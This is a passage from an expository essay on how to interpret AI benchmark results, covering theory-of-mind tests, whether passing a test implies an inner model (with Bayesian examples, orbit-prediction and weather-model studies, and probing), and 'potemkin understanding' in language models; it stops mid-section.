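Outside the two hard alterations, Claude got full marks on all ten questions with reasoning and 7 out of 10 without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it himself, but Claude without reasoning answered that he believes it contains Nike shoes. It corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new form of theory of mind.

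In one of the stories that every model got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should see the flower on the suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary included the phrase "classic false belief task" and did not mention what Adu could see. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

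The story may also be at fault. In Ullman's version the character looks around the room, but the new version omits this and states that Adu does not know what happened while he was away. A reader could think the question is where Adu will go first, and answer "the chest". De Haan and colleagues report no human answers to these stories, so we don't know how many people would have given the answer scored as correct.

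### When the character's belief is true

A simpler control is to let the character watch the move. The right answer is then the new location, so a system that always names the old one scores 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on true-belief stories. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti have proposed that success on a valid theory-of-mind test should have no simpler explanation than theory of mind, and a test without true-belief stories fails that condition.

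De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues that tested models on both false-belief and true-belief stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly and 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones.

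Kouwenhoven and colleagues investigated this pattern in 17 models whose weights are public. They used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move and in whether the final sentence says that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "goes to get" it from somewhere. They also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the first or last one. A model's answer is the place to which it gives the higher probability. The table shows the results for two sizes of OLMo 2 before they were trained to follow instructions. The stories are not in OLMo 2's training data.

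| Model and story | "Thinks" | "Goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, false belief | 93.8% | 54.2% |
| 13 billion parameters, true belief | 18.8% | 89.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, false belief | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, true belief | 35.4% | 75.0% |

Adults answer 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, so on the "thinks" version alone the smaller model would appear to beat them by 11 points. But on true-belief questions with the same verb, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

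Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose a linguistic explanation. Speakers tend to say that somebody "thinks" something when it may be false and "knows" it when it is true, so the word "thinks" is a cue that the belief may be mistaken. To test this, they measured how a smaller OLMo 2 model's internal activity differed between the two wordings, then added that difference to its activity while it processed "goes to get" stories. The model's accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as the explanation predicts.

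Among the 17 models, larger ones did better on questions about false beliefs and worse on questions about true ones. Training to follow instructions weakened the effect of the verb somewhat, while training to reason strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack theory of mind, because the verb and the familiar plot may interfere with an ability the models do have.

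The results are fairly direct evidence against measurement invariance. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder than the false-belief ones, and the verb affects adults and models similarly, but the gap between the two kinds of story is much larger in models. The same false-belief score can therefore come from different abilities in a person and a model.

### A wider range of tasks

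*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests more than false beliefs, with 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task. It was given to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Each question has four options, and each model answered it five times with the options in different orders. The Llama 2 models averaged between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

Most scores for emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. On perception tasks, which ask what another person can see or otherwise sense, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The models had to answer with a letter straight away, so some might have scored higher if they could have reasoned through the scene first.

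GPT-5.1's score may be too high. Tong and colleagues used that model to generate most of the items, and they revised or discarded items where its answers differed from those of human annotators. This may have removed questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

Reasoning models no longer make most of the errors that Ullman found in GPT-3.5. Many models from 2025 still did badly at working out what a character can see, and many of the open ones gave false-belief answers to true-belief questions. Developers have released stronger models since, so these weaknesses may have shrunk or disappeared. More reasoning does not always help, though. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Nanxu Gong and colleagues in which greater reasoning effort lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on theory-of-mind questions.

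### Predicting a move and responding to it

All of these tests score answers to questions, so in Riemer's terms they measure literal theory of mind (predicting what others think or do) but not functional theory of mind (adapting to what they think or do). Van Duijn and colleagues give Riemer's example of an opponent in rock, paper, scissors who only ever plays rock. A person who notices this will play paper, but a model might predict rock every time and still play scissors. It would lose every round, and a question-answering test would record only its correct predictions.

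Question-answering tests miss the functional side of theory of mind partly because the question reveals that somebody's belief matters, whose belief it is, and when to think about it. In a conversation or a game, the test-taker has to notice this without being asked. The answer to a test question also doesn't affect anything else the model does.

In a study by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 played a game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. People usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but it did not use the prediction in its own play and kept choosing its preferred concert. It coordinated much better when the prompt made it predict the other player's move before choosing.

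Other evidence is harder to interpret. In Decrypto, a word-guessing game played with a partner, language models did worse than people and than simple programs that compare word meanings, and reasoning models did worse than older ones. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose actions for characters in simulated scenes. The model's accuracy was consistently low, and the paper concludes that the model does not exhibit abilities like theory of mind. But a model can also choose badly because it misunderstands the rules or cannot plan.

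Winning a game does not require theory of mind either. In rock-paper-scissors, a short program can beat a player who always chooses rock by counting the player's past moves and playing whatever beats the most common one. Functional tests therefore need controls of their own. The most useful design tests both prediction and action in the same situation, as Akata's study did, because a correct prediction followed by a wrong move shows that the model failed to act on its prediction.

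According to van Duijn and colleagues, people do not typically show this gap between prediction and action. This helps explain why a child's answer about Maxi can indicate social skill. If prediction and action are less closely linked in models, evidence that the test predicts children's behaviour does not apply to models.

### What a failure shows

A model may fail an altered story because it cannot reason about beliefs, or because the alteration added another demand, such as working out what "transparent" implies. Pi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding one phrase at a time to the transparent-container stories. They ran each version of the 14 stories 20 times. In the original stories, a character reads the misleading label on a transparent container (of ice cream, for example) and is delighted to have found it.

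| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.4% |
| Anyone can see inside | 20.4% |
| She looks at the container | 40.4% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 89.6% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27.1% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 55.7% |

The last two versions are controls, which show that adding length or mentioning any mental state explains only part of the improvement. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents.

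Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited model of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. The results fit that reading poorly, because accuracy did not change when the story stated the physical fact that anyone can see inside, but rose when the story made the inference from looking to knowing, which is an inference about a mind. Tong and colleagues count perception among the capacities that make up theory of mind. By that definition, GPT-4's failure was a failure of theory of mind, though a narrower one than an inability to handle false beliefs.

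The 89.6% is not strong evidence that the rest of the ability was intact either, because once the story says that she recognised the ice cream, there is little left to work out about what she believes.

A failure is clear evidence against a capacity only when the test-taker has everything else the item requires. For Adu's flower, a tester could first ask what Adu sees when he enters the room. If the model answers "the flower on the suitcase" but then predicts that he will go to the chest, it has not connected seeing with believing. If it leaves out the flower, it has misread the scene, and its answer about Adu's belief shows little. This question serves the same purpose as asking a child where the chocolate really is, but it targets a weakness that models have been shown to have.

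A model that passed every altered version of a theory-of-mind test could still be using a method that is not specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that solves standard false-belief stories. They found components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond to stories in which a photograph no longer matches the scene and nobody has a false belief. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

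## From correct answers to an inner model

Sahin and colleagues could not have learned from Qwen2.5's answers alone how it solves false-belief stories. Its correct answers are an example of predictive success, which means giving the answers the test counts as correct. Representational adequacy also requires the system to contain an inner model whose structure matches the relevant structure of what the questions are about, and to use that model to answer. For the Maxi story, the system would need to keep one record of where the chocolate is and another of where Maxi thinks it is, and to update the second only when Maxi learns something.

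People often get from predictive success to representational adequacy by a short argument:

1. A system with the right inner model would pass the test.
2. This system passes the test.
3. Therefore, this system has the right inner model.

### An argument that runs backwards

The argument is invalid for the same reason that a wet street doesn't prove it has rained. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this mistake in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. When a network's activity correlates with brain scans, researchers tend to conclude that the network does what the brain does. They can safely assume only the converse, that if a network did what the brain does, its activity would correlate with the scans.

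Guest and Martin compare two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but you learn nothing about how one works by opening the other. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the fact that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

Reversing the first premise to "any system that passes the test has the right inner model" would make the argument valid. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, this would be one of the assumptions that a benchmark's designers have to defend. But the reversed premise is false, because a program that always names the place where the object isn't would pass a test containing only false-belief stories without having the right inner model. Guest and Martin add that researchers don't apply the reversed premise consistently. Changes too small for people to see can make a network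 label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who treat a match with human responses as proof that a network is like a human rarely treat this mismatch as proof that it isn't, and usually conclude that the network needs adjusting.

An argument can be good without being deductively valid. A doctor who sees a typical rash infers measles, because measles would produce it and the other likely illnesses would not. Someone who tests an AI system can use the same reasoning, called inference to the best explanation, to conclude that a system that passed has the right inner model, because that would explain the pass better than any other available explanation. Guest and Martin warn that switching to probabilities does not by itself solve the problem, because a probabilistic argument also needs true premises about what produces what. Here, as with the Maxi story, the crucial premise is about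 how often systems without the inner model would pass.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose that before the test we give a probability of 0.20 to the system having the right inner model and 0.80 to its relying on a shortcut. Systems with the inner model pass the test 95% of the time, and systems with a shortcut pass it 80% of the time. If the system passes, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{inner model} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.19}{0.83} \approx 0.23$$

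The pass has barely moved us. Now suppose that the designers rewrite the test so that shortcuts pass only 10% of the time:

$$P(\text{inner model} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.19}{0.27} \approx 0.70$$

A pass on the second test raises the probability to 0.70, rather than 0.23, entirely because shortcuts are less likely to pass that test. Even if systems with the inner model always passed the first test, instead of 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.24. A very high score is better evidence of an inner model than a moderately high one only if shortcuts are less likely to produce it.

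Adding more tests of the first kind helps less than adding independent tests would, because a shortcut that solves one false-belief story will usually solve others. Ten passes would raise the probability to about 0.58 if the tests were independent, meaning that a shortcut's success on one did not change its chance of success on the next. When the tests are this similar, the tenth pass may add almost nothing to the probability.

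The starting figure of 0.20 is invented, but the pass rate for shortcuts is a bigger worry because researchers can estimate it only for the shortcuts they have thought of. A tester who did not realise that the verb "thinks" hints at a mistaken belief would have set that rate too low.

### Two worlds with the same logic

One way to make a test hard to pass with shortcuts is to check whether a system's answers fit together, as well as whether each one is right. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, used both to predict actions and to explain them. The model need not resemble the human one, but it must be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract, working the same way in situations that differ only on the surface; and consistent, so that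 the mental states it infers from an action would have led it to predict that action.

In their first setting, ContainerWorld, a character named Jason is in a room with a closed box next to him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 cases. In each case, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

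The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a rule-based model of human theory of mind and of simpler versions that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o agreed most with the full model. The test is easy because the full model chooses the box, the nearer container, in 85% of cases. Jason has a reason to cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box doesn't. But GPT-4o agreed less with a rule that always chooses the box than with the full model, so it was doing more than picking the nearer container.

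The second setting, MovieWorld, has a matching case for every case in ContainerWorld. The character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or both. The drawback is now waiting instead of walking. GPT-4o again agreed best with the human-like model, though less closely than in ContainerWorld. Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether its answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching cases in the other. They also told GPT-4o what the character did and asked it to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both.

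| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

A single abstract model of minds should produce correlations close to 1, but only the correlation for beliefs comes near that. An ordinary benchmark would have given two respectable scores without revealing the mismatch.

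Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were consistent within each world. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate which mental states its action predictions implied, and compared these with the ones it inferred when asked directly. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o the mental states it had inferred and tested whether it would predict the action it had been explaining. Its predictions and inferences fell short of near-perfect agreement on both checks in both worlds. The researchers conclude that the two are "unrelated", but a lack of near-perfect agreement doesn't support so strong a claim.

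The correlation for actions may also be less bad than it looks. If GPT-4o had given all-or-nothing answers and chosen the nearer option 85% of the time in each world, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that its answers to twin cases matched about 87% of the time, compared with about 75% by chance. People might not reach a correlation of 1 either. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger nuisance than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person could be less sure that someone would do it. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use human answers as their standard, so there is no human correlation to compare with GPT-4o's. The very low correlation for desires is harder to explain in these ways.

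They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024, though they expect other language models to do similarly. Models that reason before answering gave more consistent answers to altered false-belief stories, so they might do better here too.

### Orbits without gravity

Physicists know the right inner model for a planet orbiting a star, whereas people can argue about the right inner model of a mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

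To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics on the way, they looked at how it learned something new. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the m's are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should need only a few examples to pick this up. Vafa and colleagues gave theirs 1% of the true forces in our solar system as further training, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain distance at all. When they replaced the network with a simple method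 that had access to the true masses and positions, the same search found the correct law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games proposed legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong. The legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one, so the network had kept enough information about the board to propose legal moves.

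In a small additional test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though these models had been trained on a lot of text about physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have released much stronger models since.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the original failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so its representation of distance was too imprecise for computing forces. Liu and colleagues entered positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors. They then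 varied how many past positions the network received and measured how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity.

| Positions the network could see | Force (R²) | Dimensions of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network seems to compute a force and then the next step, as Newton did. It seems to work more like Kepler when given 100, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. The Keplerian network makes more accurate predictions, so a benchmark of orbit prediction would rank it above the Newtonian one.

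The Keplerian network's inner model isn't wrong, since planets do move in ellipses, or very nearly. It is adequate for predicting where a planet will be next month, but presumably not for predicting what happens if another star passes close by, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind of network could handle radically new situations, but they did not test this. Whether an inner model is adequate therefore depends on the range of questions it is used to answer, and anyone who claims that a system has the right inner model should specify those questions.

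### Forecasts without butterflies

Weather models raise the same problem outside the toy setting. In conventional forecasting models, which solve equations for the movement of air and heat, a disturbance too small to measure grows very quickly inside storm clouds, spreads outward and affects the weather across the globe after about two weeks. Because of this butterfly effect, more precise measurements can't extend forecasts beyond a certain limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no sign of the effect in Pangu Weather, an AI model that forecast accurately.

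Three years later, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with six AI models, including GraphCast. They ran each model from several starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty and measured how fast the forecasts diverged. They also varied the size of these differences to look for a limit on how far ahead the weather could be forecast. In a conventional model, forecasts became useless after 12 or 13 days, however precise the starting data. Pangu and a newer model, Aurora, behaved as if better data could extend forecasts indefinitely.

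GraphCast seemed to do better, with a limit of about 15 days. But its early errors, which should have grown where it was raining, came from numerical noise instead, probably because graphics chips run the model at reduced precision. For two of the other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise vanished when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor. A tester who checked only whether GraphCast has a limit would have mistaken the effect of this noise for a correct result.

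Selz and Craig blame the training data. The weather records used to train the models contain errors far larger than the tiny disturbances, so the models could not learn how such disturbances grow. The failure is mostly harmless in daily forecasting because forecasts also start from large errors. The experiment used a single starting date and took another model as the standard of correctness, because the real atmosphere cannot be rerun. Selz and Craig consider the conventional models more reliable on this question, but note that Vonich and Hakim disagree.

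### When the best fit is the wrong mechanism

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often the best-fitting model has the right mechanism by testing models on data from a known model. They used 20 image-recognition networks and a dataset in which people had looked at three photographs and picked the odd one out. Using 4.5 million of these choices, they adjusted each network to predict people's choices as well as it could. Then they had one network generate artificial choices, about as inconsistent as real people's, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which one predicted new choices best.

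The network that had generated the choices ranked first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices to learn from. Other networks often ranked higher because the fitting step reshaped them, which made the networks harder to tell apart. A less flexible fit would preserve more of their differences but predict people's choices less well.

Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so a rate near 80% makes a good fit strong evidence when the true network is among the candidates, as it always was here. When researchers ask which network works most like a person, it is possible that none of the candidates works like a person, and one will still fit best.

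Noise can also give a wrong model a real advantage. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, explains this by splitting the error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one training sample to another. Suppose a model with the correct structure has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, while a simplified model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4. The error, bias squared plus variance, is 9 for the correct model and 5 for the simplified one, so the simplified model predicts better even though its structure is wrong. Liu and colleagues give a related reason for the success of their Keplerian network: a curve fitted to 100 noisy positions is more stable than a force calculated from two. Del Giudice adds that equally good predictors can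 suggest conflicting explanations.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the internal activity of brain models as well as their behaviour. A network would pass if its activity differed from a brain's no more than brain activity differs between individuals. That is a reasonable standard for the claim that a network works like a brain. It would be too strict for the claim that a system has a capacity, because different mechanisms can produce the same capacity, as when a digital clock keeps time without cogs. Such comparisons also often use flexible fitting, so they may have the problem that Avitan and Golan found.

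### Does a capacity need an inner model?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a machine learning model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They spell out what "trying" means for a language model, and their definition doesn't mention inner models. On this dispositional view, the three-step argument is mistaken because it requires something more than reliable success. People say that children can add without knowing how their brains do it, and most users of an AI system care only whether it will do the task.

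The dispositional view is hard to fault as an account of what "capability" usually means. But it doesn't make evidence of a capability easier to get, because "would reliably succeed" covers situations that nobody has tested. A tester who knows only that a network predicts ordinary orbits can't tell whether it would predict the path of a planet near a passing star. If the tester also knew that the network fits ellipses, they would have good reason to doubt that it would succeed there. On this view, an inner model isn't part of what a capacity is, but it can still be some of the best evidence of how far the capacity extends.

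Much of the disagreement with Muchovej and colleagues then disappears. Their checks for abstraction and consistency are tests of behaviour, and they never examined GPT-4o's internal workings. A dispositionalist could accept the results and say that GPT-4o lacked the ability to predict and explain actions reliably across different settings. The two sides would still disagree about an imaginary system that passed every such check by looking up answers in an enormous table. It would have the capacity in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but it would have no theory of mind in Muchovej and colleagues' sense, because a table is not a causal model. Its scores would also fail the causal account of validity, which requires the attribute being measured to cause the scores.

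In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan questions the other half of the definition of representational adequacy, the demand for matching structure. Sullivan defends the view that a model represents its target if it allows true inferences about the target, given the right key for translating the model into claims about the world. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks much less like him than an ordinary one, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it.

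That seems right, so "matching" should allow any systematic code. A network could represent distance without any single part of it getting larger as the distance grows. But Avitan and Golan's result is a reason to limit how complex the translation from the code may be, since a flexible enough translation can make different networks look alike. Sullivan is also writing about what scientists can learn from a model, which is a separate question from whether the system itself uses the information to produce its answers.

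### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can look for an inner model directly. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,296 short videos, with accompanying text, of two characters moving between three rooms on a grid. When a character closes a door, it can no longer perceive what happens on the other side. Each scene in which a character forms a false belief is paired with a matching scene in which the belief is true.

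Li and colleagues gave these scenes to two open models that accept video, together with correct and incorrect statements of what a character believed. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, components that pass information from one part of the input to another. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activity whether the statement was correct. The probes were accurate for many heads from the middle layers onward, but not for those in the first layers. The twin scenes strengthen this evidence, because a probe trained on a head that registered only where an object used to be would give wrong answers whenever the character's belief was true.

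A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In Liu and colleagues' orbit simulations, for example, the force on a planet depends only on its position, which the network receives as input. A probe can therefore recover much of the force, with an R² of about 0.9, even from the network that appears to fit ellipses. Vafa and colleagues make the related objection that several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activity, and a probe can't show which one the system relies on. A probe also finds only what researchers already know to look for.

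Li and colleagues ran a stronger test by shifting the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with correct statements. They report that the models then did significantly better on theory-of-mind questions, which is evidence that this activity influences the answers. It is weaker evidence that the activity represents beliefs. The text describes what each character can perceive, so the heads may register only whether a statement agrees with the text. In that case, the same shift might also improve answers to questions that have nothing to do with minds. Testing this would require a comparison like the one Sahin and colleagues made with photographs.

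## What a claim of understanding would need

For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,228 questions based on American school standards and tested nine open models on them. One of their research questions is how well the models "understand" secondary science. But they argue that their scores reflect "observed performance rather than underlying competence", so the title overstates their claim.

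If a model performs well on questions about photosynthesis, we can expect it to answer similar questions correctly. If it understands photosynthesis, it should also be able to work out what happens to the oxygen in a sealed jar of pondweed when the light goes off, or notice that a pupil has described the process backwards. Philosophers often describe understanding as seeing how things are connected, and James Woodward ties it to answering questions of the form "What if things had been different?". The word also suggests something about how a system reaches its answers, but philosophers disagree about whether that is part of the claim.

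### What understanding might consist in

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements, so LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on one test and EQUATION gets 76%.

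An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do. This doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP, because the ability people have in mind usually extends beyond one test. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. A model-based account defines understanding by what is inside the system, such as a representation of how distance depends on time. Only EQUATION has such a representation, whatever the two systems score.

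Either account can include further requirements, such as the right history. An image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949" arguably recognises strawberries only because its training pictures for that class showed strawberries. Another possible requirement is experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety because each relies on a different kind of evidence.

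| Account or requirement | What understanding anxiety involves | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | An inner representation of what anxiety is and how it works | Internal activity that corresponds to the key features of anxiety and affects the answers |
| Ability-based | Explaining, predicting and responding to anxiety in varied situations | Success on new and unusual cases |
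| History, as an addition | A suitable link to real anxiety, perhaps through what anxious people wrote | Records of training and later interactions |
| Experience, as an addition | Having felt something relevant | No widely accepted measure exists |

Good benchmark performance is part of understanding only on the ability-based account, and even there the results cover only a sample of the ability. On a model-based account, they are indirect evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts and suggest that different purposes call for different ones. That seems reasonable, but it would let a developer pick whichever account its model satisfies, so testers should state their account before they see the results.

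*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly credits current models with "functional understanding in bounded domains", but not with human-like, experiential understanding, because they lack bodies, continuous learning and a stable internal state.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why examiners can infer a person's understanding from a handful of answers, and why this may not work for language models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every poem. An exam therefore needs only enough questions to catch the mistakes people make.

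Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haiku. An interpretation f labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of strings S for which

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

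Suppose people had only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and "any poem with three lines". A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation would reject it. Now suppose a model rejects that poem and accepts all 5-7-5 poems except those that contain a numeral. It would pass the one-question exam but wrongly reject a haiku that contains "7 crows". Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the story about Potemkin.

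Keystones are valid tests for models if models have the same set of possible interpretations as people. This condition is stronger than necessary. Models could misunderstand haiku in ways that no person would, and an exam on haiku would still work as long as each of those misunderstandings led to at least one wrong answer. Examiners therefore need to know which misunderstandings their questions would miss.

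### Defining a concept and failing to use it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then used "soft" to complete a line that had to rhyme with "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

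The models failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55, but it is scaled so that guessing scores 1, so the models got about 27% of the answers wrong.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate session, to say which it was. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was under 2% for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o.

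In an automated version, models that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded their own answers. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Claude, for example, correctly concluded that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But an error in either answering or grading can produce a mismatch. A model that did each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would reject 32% of the answers it had tried to answer correctly.

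*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It adds that the study has no human comparison group and offers no way to prove that a keystone is sufficient. It also criticises the doubled scale, but wrongly halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. It still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time.

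Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated longer exams that required correct classifications as well as a definition, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. They also gave examples of failures that people who understand the concept would not make, to show that the tasks were not too hard. Each example is persuasive, but without a human error rate we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models.

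People's errors may also be less orderly than the theory requires. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open models on everyday reasoning problems and found similar inconsistencies in both, sometimes between prompts that differed by a single word. Everyday reasoning differs from applying a defined concept, but if models and people often make mistakes on the same problems, tests designed for people are more informative about models than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest.

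The definition also does not fit inconsistent systems. An interpretation gives every string a fixed label, so a system that accepts a poem on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday has no interpretation. GPT-4o's self-contradictions may therefore reflect unreliability instead of a strange but stable idea of what a haiku is. Read literally, the definition would also count a person's careless slip as a misunderstanding. Researchers can distinguish slips from misunderstandings by repeating questions and checking whether the errors follow a pattern.

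The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. But reasoning before answering does not always prevent this sort of failure. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could detect subtle errors introduced into definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. Sometimes a model mentioned the error in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. According to the paper, people would also find some of these errors hard to spot.

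### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for successes that shortcuts could not explain. They tested a strong version of the claim that models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. In this version, a model's behaviour comes down to surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to models without giving any examples of the output, and chose rules that made the correct text very unlike ordinary writing.

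In one experiment, models wrote stories under three conditions: an ordinary English story, an ordinary story after a prompt that listed rare letter pairs such as "qw", and a story in a language built from those pairs. If models only repeated what was in the prompt, the last two conditions would give similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in 50 stories per condition.

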